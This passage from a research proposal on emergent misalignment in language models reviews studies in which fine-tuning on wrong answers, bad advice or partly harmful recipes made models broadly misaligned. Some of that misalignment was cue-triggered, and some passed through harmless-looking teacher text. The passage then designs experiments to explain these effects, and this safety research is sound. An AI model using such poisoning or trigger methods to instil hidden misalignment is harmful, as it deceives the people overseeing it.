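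Loss reduction is closest to the efficiency measure of Soligo and colleagues, which compares solutions that exist only after fine-tuning. In slides for *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, they say they haven't validated their metrics for prediction. They also describe a concept's "significance", its effect on predictions of pretraining text, as ill defined and hard to put into practice.

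Researchers could get round this last problem by taking a direction *d* of length 1 from other data and calculating, in the original model,

initial benefit = −(gradient of the loss on the new data) · *d*

This is how quickly the loss would start to fall if training moved the activations along *d*. If it is larger for a broadly harmful direction than for a narrow one, we would expect harm to spread. But it describes only the start of training, and Nadaf's first training steps were a poor guide to where his models ended up.

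A fifth candidate is the model's own disbelief in the training answers. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, compared the probabilities that a model gave to a wrong answer and the true one before training:

belief in the wrong answer = P(wrong) / [P(wrong) + P(true)]

If the model gives the true answer a probability of 0.60 and the wrong one 0.15, its belief in the wrong answer is 0.15 / (0.60 + 0.15) = 0.20. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking or sports. The lower the model's belief in these answers before fine-tuning, the more misaligned it became, with a correlation above 0.8 in each subject. Each correlation rests on only a few training sets, so the exact figures are uncertain.

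This measure is attractive because it also suggests a prediction for weak labels. A student that strongly disbelieves its supervisor's errors should be less likely to adopt them and so gain more. The same student should become more misaligned if trained only on wrong answers. Nobody seems to have tested the two predictions together.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also tried persona vectors, which are directions associated with traits such as dishonesty. Within each subject, the training data scored higher for dishonesty as the answers became more wrong. Across all 20 datasets, though, dishonesty scores correlated at only 0.05 with later misalignment. Machiavellianism scores correlated at 0.78, but this needs a new test because Machiavellianism was picked as the best of eight traits after the results were known.

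### Both protocols on the same checkpoints

OLMo-3-7B would suit an experiment on checkpoints from across pretraining, since they are public and the finished model is easy to misalign. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that more than 95% of answers from an assistant version of the model counted as aligned. After it was trained on wrong advice about cars, careers or education, more than 40% of its answers were misaligned.

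In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) did part of this work on 17 of the model's checkpoints. They prompted each checkpoint to continue text about a malicious character and about a harmless one, then subtracted the average activations for the harmless character from those for the malicious one. The resulting "evil" direction could steer the model after 0.22% of pretraining, and directions from early checkpoints also steered the finished assistant. The method works only once the model can write coherent text, so the direction may form earlier than the method can detect.

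A laboratory could add both fine-tuning experiments as follows.

1. Give each of the 17 checkpoints the same brief training in answering questions.
2. Measure the salience of the truth, supervisor imitation, general harm and narrow harm.
3. Fine-tune one copy on 4,000 weak labels, one on correct labels and one on shuffled weak labels.
4. Fine-tune another copy on 6,000 pieces of bad medical advice, and one more on good advice in reply to the same questions.
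5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with five random seeds, using the same type of adapter and learning rate throughout.

This comes to 425 training runs. Soligo and colleagues report that their runs took between a few minutes and an hour on a single GPU, so training might need at most about 425 GPU-hours, plus time to test the models. Yao and colleagues needed months of computation for their weak-to-strong sweep, but they used hundreds of checkpoints.

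PGR is a poor outcome measure here, because at early checkpoints even the ceiling model may be worse than the supervisor. The difference between the student's accuracy and the supervisor's is safer. Free-form answers also cause trouble, since an early checkpoint may write too badly for a judge to score. Haseeb and Tahir offer an alternative that uses fixed pairs of answers:

Δ*S* = [log P(bad answer) − log P(good answer)] after fine-tuning − [the same difference] before

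In each of the three models trained on bad advice, Δ*S* was positive for nine of ten validation pairs. But one of those models had written the answers in the pairs, so a new experiment should get its pairs from another source.

The one-mechanism view requires one measure of salience to predict when each effect begins. The two effects can begin at different checkpoints, since a model may have a clear concept of harm long before it can answer hard science questions. To compare the timing fairly, researchers could define onset as the first checkpoint from which the effect exceeds its control in at least four of the five seeds.

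Almost everything improves during pretraining, so the experiment also needs a trait that develops late. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that the evil direction reached full strength by about 12 billion tokens, whereas a direction for humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. Researchers could train each checkpoint on jokes about one subject and see whether joking spreads to other subjects. If salience controls the spread, harm should start to spread at much earlier checkpoints than humour. If both start to spread at about the same checkpoint, general improvement would be the better explanation.

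### Equally accurate labels with different errors

Comparing students trained on accidentally wrong labels with students trained on deliberately wrong ones would show whether the source of an error affects accuracy, conduct or both. Medical exams suit this comparison because the answers are known and some mistakes are dangerous. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* used a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained on questions from an Indian medical exam, to label questions from a US one for students with 7 and 70 billion parameters.

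A laboratory could give the same US questions to five groups of students. One group would get correct labels. The other four would get labels with equal accuracy, perhaps 60%, but with different errors:

- the small model's own mistakes
- random mistakes
- mistakes that a capable model makes on purpose, wherever they would do the most harm
- mistakes on exactly the questions that the small model got wrong, but with the most dangerous wrong option each time.

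Comparing the small model's mistakes with the dangerous ones on the same questions would separate the effect of which questions are answered wrongly from the effect of what the wrong answers recommend. The experiment should train each group once on answer letters alone and once on letters with a short explanation, because a letter alone gives little information about who chose it.

The errors must also be equally easy to learn. Before the main experiment, researchers should train a separate copy of the student to predict each set's wrong labels, then adjust the sets until it does about equally well on all. Li and Cai also cite evidence that a supervisor helps more when its strengths complement the student's, so the overlap between the supervisor's and student's errors is worth recording.

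A misaligned model that writes explanations can pass on its misalignment even when the text looks harmless. Askin and colleagues trained Llama students on mathematics answers from misaligned teachers that started from the same Llama model. The students gave misaligned answers 25.6% of the time, compared with 6.7% for the original model. One ordinary model from a different family than the student should therefore write every explanation, including those for the correct labels.

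The small model's labels may also produce no gain to study. In the same work on distribution shift, supervisors trained on ordinary photographs labelled images with 19 kinds of corruption, and the student did worse than its supervisor on 11 of them. The corruption may also have made the true answer harder for the student to recognize, so either worse labels or lower salience could explain these failures. Running the medical experiment on familiar and unfamiliar questions, with label accuracy held constant, would help separate the two explanations.

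Several supervisors would make a failure less likely. RAVEN, the method from that paper, combines their predictions into one training target:

target = θ₁ · (supervisor 1) + … + θ*ₘ* · (supervisor *M*), where the weights θ add up to 1

The weights stay equal at first, while the student trains only on examples where every supervisor agrees. RAVEN tends to weight the more accurate supervisors more heavily, which is weak evidence for the one-mechanism view because it suggests that accurate labels are easier for students to fit. For the medical experiment, a single supervisor is better, since mixing several would change the errors under study.

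The main outcomes would be accuracy on new exam questions, the results of a linear probe for the true answers, and behavior on subjects other than medicine. Some of the behavior questions should look like the exam, because misalignment may appear only when prompts resemble the training data. *Conditional misalignment* trained models on 6,000 recipes, of which 10%, 20% or 30% were harmful fish recipes. The models gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but they gave some when a prompt contained cues related to fish or the sea.

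The experiment also needs enough answers to detect small effects. Distinguishing a misalignment rate of 2% from one of 5% takes about 585 independent answers from each model, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. Answers to the same question tend to resemble one another, so more would be needed in practice. Soligo and colleagues scored 400 answers for each model and seed.

*Knowingly Wrong* is the closest test so far. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues had a model write wrong answers, rewrote them up to three times to make them worse, and sorted them into five levels of severity. They used correct answers as a control. In mathematics, misaligned answers rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the worst, with little loss of general ability.

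One problem in the experiment has the answer 108. The mildest wrong solution gives 110, which looks like a slip. The worst misreads the question, miscalculates and gives 240, which looks deliberate or absurd. Severity, disbelief and apparent intent therefore rise together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. It also had no weak supervisor. The result is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's finding that subtle errors misaligned GPT-4o slightly more than obvious ones, so the relationship between severity and misalignment may depend on the model or the data.

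A second experiment in the paper comes closer to isolating belief. The researchers trained the model to contradict 12 facts it already knew, such as the result of the Brexit referendum. They produced one set of training answers by telling a model to assert the falsehood and never admit it was false, and another by describing a world in which the falsehood was true. They removed these instructions before training. The first set caused more misalignment for at least 11 of the 12 facts. Among models trained on that set, those that still represented the true fact more strongly after training were also more misaligned.

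This suggests that a weakly supervised student that repeats its supervisor's errors while still representing the truth might be in a similar state to those models. If so, the students most at risk of bad conduct would be those that have a clear concept of the truth but still follow the supervisor in their answers.

### Making one concept more salient

One experiment can make both effects depend on the same concept, harm. In the weak-to-strong half, a student model would learn from weak labels which of two replies is more harmful. In the other half, a copy of that model would train on bad medical advice. If salience drives both effects, making harm more salient should improve the student's judgements and make the copy's bad behaviour spread further beyond medical advice.

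Researchers could split one base model into four branches and train each on, say, a billion more tokens of

- stories and reports in which people do harm in many areas of life
- similar text in which the harm occurs only in medicine
- text about the same areas of life without the harm
- ordinary pretraining text.

None of the text should be in question-and-answer form, because that could teach harmful replies directly. The medical branch matters because it strengthens the narrow rival concept. If one mechanism explains both results, training on bad medical advice should cause less misalignment in other areas when it starts from that branch than when it starts from the branch whose text covers many kinds of harm.

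Before either kind of fine-tuning, researchers must check that the extra text changed salience as intended. In *Alignment Pretraining*, the choice of pretraining data changed the models' normal behaviour but not their resistance to emergent misalignment. This may be because salience doesn't matter, or because the data didn't change how salient general harm was relative to narrow harm. Askin and colleagues' work with an artificial language has a similar ambiguity. For weak labels, Burns and colleagues' gains from extra unlabelled text at least suggest that changing salience this way is feasible.

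The text about harm could itself make a branch behave badly, so each branch needs a test before it is trained on bad advice. Harmless fine-tuning can shift a model's answers too, so *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) measures how far each model drifts after training on neutral data and counts only larger changes. It uses 200 multiple-choice questions for each type of misalignment and randomizes which letter marks the bad option. The same kind of test could be used on the branches.

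### Removing a direction

Steering experiments have shown that removing a direction can reduce emergent misalignment. A new experiment would remove the same direction while a student learns from weak labels. Researchers would use prompts or separate labelled data to extract a harm direction and a truth direction from the original model, so that both directions exist before fine-tuning. They would then remove one direction at every training step and during testing.

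The experiment needs three tasks: judging science questions from weak labels, judging harm from weak labels, and learning from bad medical advice. If one mechanism explains both results, removing the harm direction should reduce broad misalignment and the gain in judging harm. It need not spoil the science task, because a shared process can still select different concepts. Removing the truth direction should mainly affect the science task.

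The control direction should carry about as much of the variation in the model's activations as the direction under test. A random direction usually carries very little, so removing it would be too easy a comparison. If the harm and truth directions overlap, researchers should also repeat the experiment using only the part of each at right angles to the other.

Format is another complication, since a direction from one dataset can make a model trained on another behave worse. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* also extracted directions from Qwen models trained on bad medical advice and on the same advice rewritten as code, and the average similarity between the directions was only 0.46. It would be better to take directions from several formats and remove all of them. A new probe after training could then show whether the model had learned to represent harm in some other way.

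### Predictions and refutations

| Experiment | One-mechanism view | Error structure | Similarity to training data | Tasks and characters differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same checkpoints | One measure of salience predicts when each effect begins | Gains need useful features and errors that are hard to learn; no prediction for harm | Harm is strongest on test questions that the checkpoint represents like the training requests; no prediction for gains | The effects may begin at different times and follow different measures |
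| Equally accurate labels | Accuracy depends on the salience of truth against imitation; dangerous errors spread if general harm is salient | Accuracy depends on how easily the student learns the errors, whatever their source | Bad conduct fades with distance from the exam questions | Deliberate errors change conduct but leave the truth readable |
| More salient harm | Better judgements of harm and wider spread of harm | Judgements change only if the features or the ease of learning the errors change | Spread changes only if the distances change | Judgement and conduct can change separately |
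| Removed harm direction | Less misalignment and a smaller gain in judging harm; little effect on science | Gains change only if removal affects useful features or the learning of errors | The effect depends on which data supplied the direction | Conduct changes more than judgement |

The further-pretraining experiment is the greatest threat to the one-mechanism view. Suppose the extra text makes general harm more salient relative to narrow harm, and the student becomes better at judging harm. If training on bad medical advice still causes no broader misalignment than before, salience doesn't control both effects. A defender could always propose another measure of salience, so researchers should publish theirs before they see the results.

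The error-structure view would fail as a complete explanation of weak-to-strong gains if the supervisor's errors were equally hard for the branches to learn but the branches still gained different amounts. Since the labels are identical, the difference would have to come from what the student already represents. This result would not rule out the weaker claim that error structure contributes to the gains.

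The similarity view would be less plausible if harm were just as common on distant questions as on near ones, or if two sets of equally harmful replies to the same questions led to different conduct because only one set appeared deliberate.

If tasks and characters are different kinds of concept, some intervention should change a model's conduct while leaving its judgement mostly intact. The view would lose its main support if conduct and judgement always changed together, both when researchers made harm more salient and when they removed the direction that represents it. A smaller change in judgement wouldn't support the view if the test of judgement were less sensitive, so researchers first need to confirm that both tests can detect changes of known size.
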